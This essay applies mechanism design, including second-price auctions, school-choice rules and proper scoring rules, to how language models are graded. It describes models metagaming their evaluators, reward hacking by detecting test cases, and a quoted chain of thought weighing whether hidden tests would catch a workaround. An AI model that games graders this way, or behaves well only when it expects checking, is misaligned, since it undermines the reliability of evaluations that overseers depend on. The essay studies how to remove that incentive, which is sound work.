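# Relieving AI agents of the need to reason strategically about how they are scored

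## Strategic reasoning, truthful reporting and AI graders

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with setting rules for people who hold private information and may misstate it. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a school board does not know which school each family prefers. Both have to ask, and people may do better by answering untruthfully. Under some rules, however, nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the other participants do, so someone who understands the rules has no reason to study the others.

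AI developers have a similar problem. They train and test language models by scoring what the models produce, and researchers have found models reasoning about how the scoring works and what will earn a high mark. Mechanism design suggests changing the scoring so that this reasoning gains nothing. That would solve the problem only if such a scoring scheme exists for the task and if a model trained to produce high-scoring answers would actually stop reasoning this way.

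### The second-price auction

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes and payments. A *report* is whatever a participant submits to the mechanism, such as a bid or a ranking of schools. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed the standard example, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

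Suppose the item is worth 30 to a bidder. She gains 30 − *p* if she wins at price *p*, and nothing if she loses. Her rivals affect her gain only through their highest bid, which in this example could be 20, 29 or 35. The table shows her gain from several bids under Vickrey's rule and in an ordinary "first-price" auction, where the winner pays her own bid.

| Highest rival bid | Second-price, she bids 25 | Second-price, she bids 30 | Second-price, she bids 40 | First-price, she bids 25 | First-price, she bids 30 |
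|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second-price rule, no entry in any row beats the one for bidding 30, because her bid determines only whether she wins, and the rival's bid sets the price. If she lowers her bid to 25, the result changes only when the rival bids between 25 and 30, and then she misses an item she could have bought at a profit. If she raises it to 40, the result changes only when the rival bids between 30 and 40, and then she buys at a loss. The same holds for any other bid she makes and any rival bid. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives a short formal proof that treats separately the cases where the truthful bid wins and where it loses.

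Bidding 30 is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is at least as good for the agent as any other bid, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is *strategyproof* when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. Under this rule, misreporting never earns the agent more, but it doesn't always earn less. For example, when the rival bids 20, bids of 25, 30 and 40 all earn 10.

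Suppose someone offers to tell the bidder, before she bids, what the highest rival bid will be. In the second-price auction the tip is worthless, since she would bid 30 anyway (or something that earns the same). In the first-price auction it is worth paying for, because she has to bid below her true value to gain anything, and how far below depends on the rival's bid. If she thinks 20, 29 and 35 are equally likely, her best bid without the tip is just over 20, which wins one time in three and earns about 3.3 on average. With the tip, she would bid just over 20 or just over 29 and stay out against 35, earning about 3.7 on average.

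Real bidders rarely get such tips, so they have to forecast. Vickrey analyzed a simple case in which each of *N* bidders draws a value at random, evenly spread between zero and a common maximum. In equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing strategy alone, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true value. Our bidder would offer 15 against one rival and 24 against four. Her report changes even though her valuation doesn't, because the report now also depends on her beliefs about the competition. Vickrey showed that the seller gains nothing from this calculation in the same simple case, since both kinds of auction bring the same price on average.

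The second-price rule removes the guesswork because a bidder wins exactly when the price she would have to pay is below the value she reported. Charging winners less than they bid is not enough. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, and found that bidders would again have to guess their rivals' bids. Suppose a bidder values the item at 30 and the top two rival bids are 35 and 20. If she bids 36, she wins, pays 20 and gains 10, where an honest bid would have lost. If the rivals bid 35 and 33 instead, she loses 3 with the same bid.

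For this result, Vickrey assumed that bidders do not collude, and he worried that a seller might add a fake bid just below the top one. If the seller can see her bid of 30 and invent a rival bid of 29.99, she pays almost her full bid, as she would in a first-price auction. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Nisan derives, sets a much more general limit. It concerns rules that pick one of three or more outcomes from people's rankings, where any ranking is possible and no money changes hands. The only strategyproof rules of that kind that leave every outcome attainable are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking decides. Designers can avoid this limit by using payments or, in some cases, by narrowing the kinds of preference people can have. *Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms* (Satterthwaite, 2008) states that useful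 strategyproof mechanisms do not exist in general but do exist for several economically important classes of problem. A designer therefore has to check whether a problem belongs to one of those classes.

### Why economists want the property

Vickrey favored the second-price auction because it saves bidders effort, as well as getting the item to the person who values it most. Bidders no longer have to appraise the whole market as well as the item, as they do in a first-price auction, which he called "a considerable saving in mental strain". Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, adds that spying on other players becomes a waste of money.

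A different reason came from Boston's public schools. Until 2005, the city filled each school with the children who had ranked it first, in order of priority (siblings at the school, living within walking distance, then a lottery), before considering anyone's second choice. A family that ranked a popular school first and didn't get in could find its second choice already full. Some parents understood this, and the West Zone Parents Group, which met regularly before admissions season, advised its members to pick a less popular school as a "safe" second choice.

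Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for families who had not worked this out. They could not observe true preferences, so they looked for students who ranked second a school with more first-choice applicants than seats. This is a mistake under any preferences, because nobody gets in that way. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19%) put two such schools at the top of their lists, and 782 of those ended up with no assignment. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list by deleting the wasted choice, but this is a lower bound on the harm.

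In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) modelled a city where some families are sincere and report their true rankings, while others are sophisticated and choose the best response to everyone else. Under the old Boston rule, the results are those one would expect if sincere children had lost their priority to sophisticated ones at every school they did not rank first. Boston's planners recommended a strategyproof replacement, saying it "levels the playing field", and the city adopted one in 2005. The leader of the West Zone group had testified against the change.

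Boston's officials also wanted to know what families liked. Under the old rule, between 77% and 86% of students in the main entry grades received their stated first choice, but families had been moving their first choices towards schools they could get, so the figure partly measured how well they had strategised. Thomas Payzant, then the superintendent, argued that the new system would supply "more credible data about school choices". *Beyond Truth-Telling* (Fack, Grenet and He, 2015) quotes him but warns that students may still not list their true preferences. It studied 1,590 students applying to 11 Paris high schools under the same type of algorithm that Boston had adopted, and found clear evidence against the assumption that they had listed their true preferences. A student who expects no chance at a popular school may leave it off the list, since including it would probably change nothing.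 Many districts also cap the length of the list, which means the system is no longer strategyproof. Even when a system is strategyproof, people may not recognise that it is, which led Li to define a stricter property, obvious strategyproofness.

### Graders, training and chains of thought

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. Many then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Over many rounds, the model acquires whatever habits scored well, whether or not the developers intended them.

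The *grader* is the automated process or person that assigns the score. For a programming task, it is often a set of tests that the finished code must pass. For an essay, it may be a second model that follows a marking guide. The *evaluator* is the grader together with whoever sets its rules and acts on its scores. This includes a company that withholds a model from release because of a bad result, even if its staff did none of the grading.

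Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is the most direct evidence of whether a model is reasoning about its evaluator, but it is incomplete because a model may take something into account without writing it down.

One such passage appears in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The testers gave a model an impossible software task to see whether it would falsely claim to have finished. Partway through, the model wrote that "there could be hidden tests not visible that might verify other aspects" of its work, then considered whether those tests would catch its workaround for the requirements. The model was in nearly the same position as the first-price bidder, with the hidden tests in place of the rival's bid.

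The broadest term for what the model was doing is *evaluator-modelling*, which means reasoning about what the evaluator checks, rewards or will do, in order to choose an output. This is often innocent, as when a model plans its answer around a scoring rule in its instructions, much as a student might use a marking scheme. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. They borrow it from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Their definition excludes the model that follows a scoring rule in its instructions, because everything that model knows about the scoring comes from the scenario itself.

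*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can occur without metagaming, just as metagaming can occur without it. A model may remark that a situation looks like a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Another may obey an instruction because a monitor could catch a violation, without considering whether it is in a test or in real use. A model may also recognize a test but misjudge what it rewards. The field uses the term more loosely. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) discusses under this heading models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and models that reason about "what the grader wants", both of which go well beyond noticing a test.

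The remaining two terms concern what drives a model's behaviour and what results from it. *Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that speculates about hidden tests but writes the same code regardless shows little reward-seeking. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance with code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. A model can do this without thinking about the grader, since training can reinforce a shortcut it found by chance. Thinking about the grader also need not lead to hacking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report a stretch of training in which metagaming rose while successful reward hacking stayed very low. A developer who has eliminated reward hacking therefore cannot assume that the model has stopped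 reasoning about its grader.

That reasoning matters even where it does no immediate damage. If a model behaves well in a test because it expects someone to be checking, the result is weak evidence of what it will do when it expects nobody to be. Boston's first-choice figures were hard to interpret for much the same reason.

The comparison with the auction is imperfect. A bidder in Vickrey's auction knows the rule and is unsure only of the other bids, whereas a model is often unsure of the rule itself, including which tests will run, what the marking guide rewards and what someone will do with the score. To match the second-price rule, a scoring scheme would have to make the honest answer score at least as well as any other under every evaluator the model might face. The bidder can also follow the argument for bidding what the item is worth to them and act on it immediately, while a model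 brings habits from earlier training, where guessing what the grader wanted may well have raised its score. Can a scoring scheme make honesty the best strategy for a graded model, and would the model then stop guessing at the grader?

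## Working out what an agent gains by modelling its evaluator

Before changing a scoring scheme, a designer can calculate how much a model would gain from knowing exactly who or what is grading it. This requires only a list of the evaluators the model might think it faces and the payoff for each answer under each evaluator.

### The value of evaluator information

Let *r* be the agent's report, *e* the evaluator, and *U*(*r*, *e*) the payoff the agent expects from submitting *r* to *e*. The agent doesn't know which evaluator it faces but gives each a probability. The *value of evaluator information* is

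*V* = E_e[max_r *U*(*r*, *e*)] − max_r E_e[*U*(*r*, *e*)]

where max_r selects the best report and E_e averages over the evaluators, using the agent's probabilities. In the first term, the agent learns which evaluator it faces and then picks the best report for it. In the second, it has to pick one report for all of them. The tip about the rival's bid was a case of this, with the rival's bid in the place of *e*. It was worth about 3.7 − 3.3 in the first-price auction and nothing in the second-price auction.

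Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much an agent gains by learning something before it acts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses this concept to determine which facts an AI system has an incentive to observe.

The report that does best on average may fall short of the ideal report for a particular evaluator, and *V* is the average of these shortfalls. No shortfall can be negative, so *V* is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one report is best for every evaluator the agent thinks possible. One proof in *Agent Incentives* (2021) relies on the opposite case, in which every optimal policy depends on some variable, so being able to observe that variable strictly raises the payoff the agent can attain.

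If finding out about the evaluator takes effort worth *c*, the agent gains from it only when *V* exceeds *c*. Even then it may not gain, because *V* is calculated for an agent that identifies the evaluator with certainty, and a guess is worth less. A language model may need only a few extra sentences in its chain of thought to find out, so a small *V* can be enough. In training, *U* can stand for the reward, and *V* is then the most that knowing the grader could add to the model's average reward. If *V* is zero, this knowledge can't raise the average reward, but a trained model may still look for it.

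### A forecast under two possible scoring rules

Suppose an agent believes an event has probability 0.7 and has to report a probability *r*. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent is equally likely to be scored by a squared-error rule, which gives a score of 1 − (*r* − *y*)², or an absolute-error rule, which gives a score of 1 − |*r* − *y*|. The table shows the agent's expected scores for three reports.

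| Scoring rule | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Absolute error | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.70 |

Under the squared-error rule, the agent's best report is its actual belief, 0.7. Under the absolute-error rule, its expected score is 0.3 + 0.4*r*, so its best report is 1. An agent that knows the rule therefore reports 0.7 or 1 accordingly, and has an expected score of (0.79 + 0.70)/2 = 0.745. An agent that doesn't know the rule has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.9*r* − 0.5*r*², which peaks at 0.705 when *r* = 0.9. So *V* = 0.745 − 0.705 = 0.04. A hint that names the right rule four times in five would be worth half as much, 0.02.

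The agent that reports 0.9 has already modelled its evaluator to some extent, since it has considered which rules are likely and hedged between them. Honestly reporting 0.7 whatever the rule would have earned 0.685. Modelling the evaluator can therefore gain 0.06 over honest reporting, with 0.02 from hedging and 0.04 from learning the rule. A designer should compute both gains, because *V* leaves out the one from hedging.

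The gain also varies with the agent's belief. At a belief of 0.5, the absolute-error rule gives the same expected score for every report, so the agent loses nothing by reporting 0.5 under both rules. When the agent is certain of the event, both rules favour a report of 1. *V* is therefore zero at both beliefs, and it peaks at about 0.042 when the belief is two-thirds. Someone who tried the calculation only on questions the agent finds very easy would wrongly conclude that it gains almost nothing from studying the grader.

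The squared-error rule is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that the agent's expected score is highest only when it reports its actual belief (the next section shows why). If both possible rules are strictly proper, 0.7 is the best report under each, so the agent doesn't need to know which rule applies, and *V* is zero whatever probabilities it assigns to them.

A *V* of zero doesn't guarantee honesty, however. If the agent knew it faced the absolute-error rule, it would have nothing left to learn and would report 1. The designer has to check both that one report is best under every evaluator and that this report is honest.

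An agent's honesty can also depend on not knowing which grader will score it. Suppose an agent believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports a probability *r*. Two graders both penalise squared error, but one adds 0.2*r* to the score to reward confident forecasts, and the other subtracts 0.2*r* to penalise them. If the agent can't tell which grader it will get, the biases cancel and its best report is 0.7. If it can tell, it reports 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second, and gains 0.01 on average. A developer who tested the agent before it could recognise the graders would find it honest, and might not expect its reports to change later.

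Yan (2024), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, proves in general that giving participants more information about one another can break an honest equilibrium but can never create one. If participants receive signals about one another, truth-telling has to be optimal after every possible signal. Without the signals, it only has to be optimal on average across them, which is a weaker condition. Yan also studies a case where extra information helps the designer by eliminating bad equilibria, and gives it only to participants for whom truth-telling is already a dominant strategy, so that it can't give them a reason to lie.

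### Not knowing the rivals and not knowing the rule

Mechanism design usually assumes that participants know the rule for certain, as the bidder did in the auction. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) state this assumption in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*: "each agent knows the precise form of the mechanism". Strategyproofness means an agent doesn't need to study the other participants, but it doesn't help an agent that is unsure whether the mechanism is strategyproof.

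Economists have paid much more attention to what participants know about each other. In 1987 Robert Wilson complained that game theory treats too many things as common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, knows that everybody else knows them, and so on. He accepted this assumption for the trading rules, but not for one participant's estimate of another's preferences. In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris took up his complaint and asked which mechanisms work whatever the participants believe about one another.

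Novikov (2026) states their main result in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*. In a broad class of settings, a designer can obtain the intended outcome in equilibrium, whatever beliefs the participants hold, if and only if the outcome rule is *ex post incentive compatible*. Under such a rule, each participant would still do best by reporting honestly after learning everyone else's private information, provided the others report honestly. The equivalence can fail in other settings, for instance when the payments have to balance. If each participant's payoff from an outcome depends only on their own private information, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as strategyproofness.

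The argument is similar to the one about *V*. A participant might be certain who the rivals are and what they want, so a mechanism that works for all beliefs must make honesty the best choice against every possible set of rivals. Honesty is then also best on average, however the participant weighs the possibilities.

Making honesty optimal whatever a participant believes is a demanding requirement, and a designer who can rule out some beliefs may need less. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) lets the designer specify which beliefs each kind of participant might hold, and requires honesty to be optimal only under those beliefs. The framework includes the strictest case, where any belief is possible.

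Much of this carries over to a graded model, with the unknown scoring rule in place of the unknown rivals, but the designer has less control here. An auctioneer can make every rival bid irrelevant by adopting the second-price rule, whereas adopting a strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove the model's suspicion of other rules. Suppose the developer always uses squared error, but the model thinks absolute error is equally likely. The model still reports 0.9, and *V* is still 0.04, because the formula averages over the evaluators the model considers possible, whether or not they exist.

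The developer can try to convince the model of the real rule, or make sure that every rule the model has reason to suspect also rewards honesty. Convincing the model may be hard. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that participants may distrust a designer who tells them that honesty is in their interest. They could try to check the claim by examining the mechanism's specification, but *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) finds that this is typically extremely hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle every case. A model that sees a one-line description of its grader in a prompt has even less information to check.

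### Limiting how deep the reasoning goes

If a designer can't bring *V* to zero, they may still be able to limit the kind of modelling that benefits the agent. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) studies mechanisms in which an agent needs beliefs about what the other agents want, and confidence that they are rational, but never has to consider what they believe.

Börgers and Li's main example is a sale between one seller and one buyer. If nobody can be forced to trade and no outside money comes in, the only strategyproof mechanisms are posted prices, where the designer names a price without consulting either side and they trade if both agree. Say the price is 50, the seller would accept anything above 20, and the buyer would pay up to 40. They don't trade, although both could have gained. Börgers and Li suggest treating the 50 as a cap and letting the seller lower it.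 The buyer still just accepts any price he is willing to pay. The seller has to estimate how much he would pay, but she doesn't have to consider what he believes about her.

In a double auction, the buyer and seller each name a price. The seller wants to ask for slightly less than the buyer will offer. But the buyer's offer depends on what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to offer, and so on with no natural stopping point.

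Under the price cap, a seller can still gain from studying the buyer. If she knew that the buyer would pay 40, she would charge 40, so her *V* is positive. But she escapes the endless regress. A fixed marking guide has a similar effect on a graded model, which can gain by guessing what the guide rewards but has no reason to consider predictions of its own behaviour. If a monitor changes its checks according to what it thinks the model is hiding, the model has reason to consider the monitor's beliefs too. A strategically simple mechanism can still be hard to understand, because Börgers and Li leave aside other sources of difficulty, such as a very large set of possible choices or a complicated link between choices and outcomes.

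### Agents that have to work out their own answer

In the standard second-price auction, the bidder knows what the item is worth to her. If she has to pay to find out, she may have a reason to study her rival, even though she has no reason to misreport that value.

Suppose an item is worth either 0 or 60 to a bidder, with equal chance, and she can pay 4 for an appraisal that tells her which. Her only rival will bid either 20 or 100, also with equal chance, and she can pay 1 to find out which.

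- If she investigates nothing, she bids her average value of 30. She wins only against the bid of 20, and expects to gain 5.
- If she gets the appraisal, she bids 60 or 0. One time in four she wins an item worth 60 for 20, which is worth 10 on average, or 6 after the cost.
- If she looks into the rival first, she skips the appraisal when the bid is 100, since she can't profit anyway. When it is 20, she gets the appraisal and expects 20 − 4 = 16. Her overall expectation is 8 − 1 = 7.

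Her best plan is to look into her rival, even though she always bids honestly, because what she learns helps her decide whether her own appraisal is worth buying. *V* captures this if *r* stands for her whole plan, including what she investigates. A dominant strategy for bidding needn't be part of a dominant strategy for bidding and investigating together.

Larson and Sandholm call this strategic deliberation, and describe the same motive in the second-price auction in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* (2004). Their follow-up, *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents* (2005), examines whether a better mechanism could remove this motive, and proves that no mechanism meets four conditions for every possible combination of agents' abilities, costs and problems. The first is that each agent's choices must be able to affect the outcome. The second is that the mechanism must leave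 agents to work out their own preferences. The third is that, in equilibrium, no agent has an incentive to spend resources working out another's preferences. The fourth, which is weaker than requiring truthfulness, is that no agent has an incentive to act in a way that would convince the others that its true preferences are impossible.

The proof constructs two agents. One can work out its own value with almost no effort. The other, like the bidder above, needs more effort to work out its own value than its rival's, so it investigates the rival first. A designer might try to make that investigation unnecessary by releasing information during the process, as an ascending auction does when it shows who is still bidding. But if the information shows the second agent when to give up, the first can gain by pretending to have a high value. If it doesn't, the second agent goes back to investigating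 its rival.

Larson and Sandholm show only that any such mechanism fails for some combinations, which may be rare, and they suspect that this happens mainly when agents differ in how easily they can work things out. Later results, however, suggest that the problem is widespread. *Informationally Simple Incentives* (Gleyze and Pernoud, 2023) finds that, exceptional cases aside, agents have an incentive to learn about others' preferences unless the mechanism meets a condition that "rules out most economically meaningful mechanisms". *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2011) considers the sale of a single item to bidders with independent private values who must pay to learn their own. It proves that the auctions with dominant strategies are exactly sequential posted-price auctions, which make bidders take-it-or-leave-it offers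 in turn. A bidder quoted a price can decide whether an appraisal is worthwhile without knowing anything about the other bidders.

A model can also gain from knowing how it is scored when finding the right answer takes effort. Strictly proper scores remove the reason to misreport a belief the model already holds, but they don't determine how hard it should work to improve that belief. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and can learn the truth through effort equivalent to 0.1 points of score. The grader uses squared error, and the question is equally likely to carry full weight or a tenth of it. Learning the truth raises the expected score by 0.25 at full weight and by 0.025 at a tenth. If the model doesn't know the weight, it does best to work on every question, for an average net gain of 0.0375. If it knows the weight, it works only on full-weight questions, and its average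 net gain is 0.075. The difference, *V*, is 0.0375, even though both possible scoring rules are strictly proper. The developer still gets honest reports, but the model puts less work into some of them.

### Where to look for a positive *V*

For each of these possibilities, someone designing or judging an evaluation can list the evaluators the model might suspect and the best response to each.

- The score may be improper, so that some report other than the agent's belief does at least as well. Try several beliefs, since the gain can vanish at 0.5 and at certainty. If the model already knows the rule, *V* may be zero while misreporting still pays.
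- The agent may have an outside stake, meaning that it gains or loses something through its report besides the score for accuracy. In the setting of *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), for example, the designer scores an agent's stated confidence and also uses it to decide whether to approve what the agent proposes. Such an agent can gain by knowing how much confidence is enough for approval.
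- The grader may see only part of the quality of the work, in which case the agent gains by knowing which part.
- The model may not know the rule, or may not believe what the developer says about it. Include the rules it could reasonably suspect, even if nobody uses them.
- Finding the right answer may take effort. Count the decision about how hard to work as part of the report, because knowing the evaluator can change that decision even when it leaves the final answer honest.

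## Scoring reports against outcomes that can be checked

The easiest reports to score are those that can be checked later, such as a forecast of rain or a model's confidence that its answer to an arithmetic problem is right. The designer picks questions with definite answers, tells the model how it will be scored, and asks for a probability before revealing the outcome. A fixed formula then computes a score from the probability and the outcome.

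### Strictly proper scoring rules

Let *S*(*r*, *y*) be the score for reporting a probability *r*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the event has probability *p* expects to score

*p* *S*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *S*(*r*, 0).

Under a strictly proper rule, only *r* = *p* maximises this expectation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than *p*, even if others tie with it. For example, a rule that gives every report one point is proper, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest.

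The squared-error rule from the forecasting example is usually called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. With *S*(*r*, *y*) = 1 − (*r* − *y*)², the expected score is

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − (*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the agent's report doesn't affect it. The middle term is zero when *r* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting its belief. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01, and misreporting by 0.2 lowers it by 0.04, in either direction and at any belief.

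The logarithmic score is ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. Its expected value, *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), has the slope *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above it, so the best report is again *p*. But the two rules treat reports near 0 or 1 very differently. The table shows how much an agent with a belief of 0.7 loses on average by reporting something else.

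| Report | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.09 | infinite |

Many other scoring rules are also strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some irregular cases, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards throughout. The height of the curve at *p* is the score that an honest agent with belief *p* expects. If the agent reports *r* instead, it expects the height, at *p*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at *r*, so any report other than *p* lowers the agent's expected score. Designers can therefore choose where misreporting lowers the expected score most, by making the curve bend more sharply there.

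A designer can also make a proper score improper by transforming it. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant keeps it proper. But weather forecasters often use a "skill score", which expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although with the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

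### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't require the model to state a probability. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

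*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that marking answers only right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. The paper proves that abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score under such grading, even if the model is unsure which answers the grader will accept, provided it knows the grading works this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used this kind of grading. In the tenth, WildBench, a second model marks answers from 1 to 10, and the marking guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

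*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, calls guessing "a dominant strategy" under such grading. In its example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Information about the evaluator doesn't help a model choose between guessing and abstaining, but the grading still rewards bluffing.

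### A penalty for wrong answers

The repair is to make wrong answers cost something. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, and give 1 point for a right answer, −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below, so answering pays only above confidence *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. Setting *t* to 0 brings back right-or-wrong grading.

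American college-entrance tests used to have penalties like this, and some Indian entrance exams may still have them. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing that each question state the threshold and the penalty, and that existing benchmarks adopt them, since a separate test for hallucination won't outweigh dozens of leaderboards that reward guessing.

If the grader does not disclose *t*, a model can again gain by guessing how it will be scored. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer and considers *t* equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Answering would score 0.4 on average under the lower threshold and −2 under the higher one, so without more information the model does best to abstain and score 0. If it could find out the threshold, it would answer under the lower one and abstain under the higher, scoring 0.2 on average. The value of evaluator information is therefore 0.2. Stating *t*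 in the question reduces this value to zero, as long as the model believes the statement. It also makes comparisons between models fairer, because with a hidden threshold, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one can depend on a number that neither was given.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric" question. They prefer to state the rule as partial credit for abstaining (1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining, 0 for a wrong one), which leads to the same decisions and is easier to follow. If the stated credit for abstaining is 75%, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Under open rubrics, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini.

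One simple way to reduce hallucination is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did this on every SimpleQA question, all four made fewer errors. But it also cut accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy alone has a reason not to use it.

Stated thresholds also let an evaluator test a model's behaviour. The evaluator can ask the same questions at several values of *t* and check that the model abstains more as *t* rises and that at least a fraction *t* of the answers it gives are right.

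### Asking for a number instead

A designer who doesn't want to state a threshold can ask for a confidence *r* and let the grader apply the threshold. If *r* is above *t*, the answer counts and earns 1 if it is right or −*t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong. Otherwise the grader treats it as an abstention. An honest *r* is the best report for every *t*, because the answer then counts only when its expected score is higher than the score for abstaining. This works like the second-price auction, with the stated confidence as the bid and the threshold as the highest rival bid. Guessing *t* doesn't help the model, even if the grader never reveals it.

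Averaging over thresholds turns this scheme into a Brier score. First multiply all the points at each threshold by 1 − *t*, which doesn't change whether answering pays. A right answer now earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*. If *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a model that reports *r* earns on average

- ∫₀ʳ (1 − *t*) d*t* = *r* − *r*²/2 if its answer is right, and
- −∫₀ʳ *t* d*t* = −*r*²/2 if it is wrong.

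Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − *r*)² and −*r*², which is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this equivalence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the score remains strictly proper if designers weight some thresholds more than others, as long as every threshold has some weight.

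### Training models on these scores

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models on this reward. In their method the model reasons, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain it is and states a confidence *r*. With *y* = 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

*R* = *y* − (*r* − *y*)².

The first term is needed because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With the first term included, an answer that has probability *p* of being right and is given with confidence *r* earns *p*² − (*r* − *p*)² on average. The model maximizes this by reporting *r* = *p*, which leaves *p*², and choosing the answer most likely to be right.

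Damani and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The table compares the original model with versions trained on correctness alone or on the combined reward, both on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

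| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed (72.7%, against 72.9%). The scoring mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the correctness-trained model the same instruction reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

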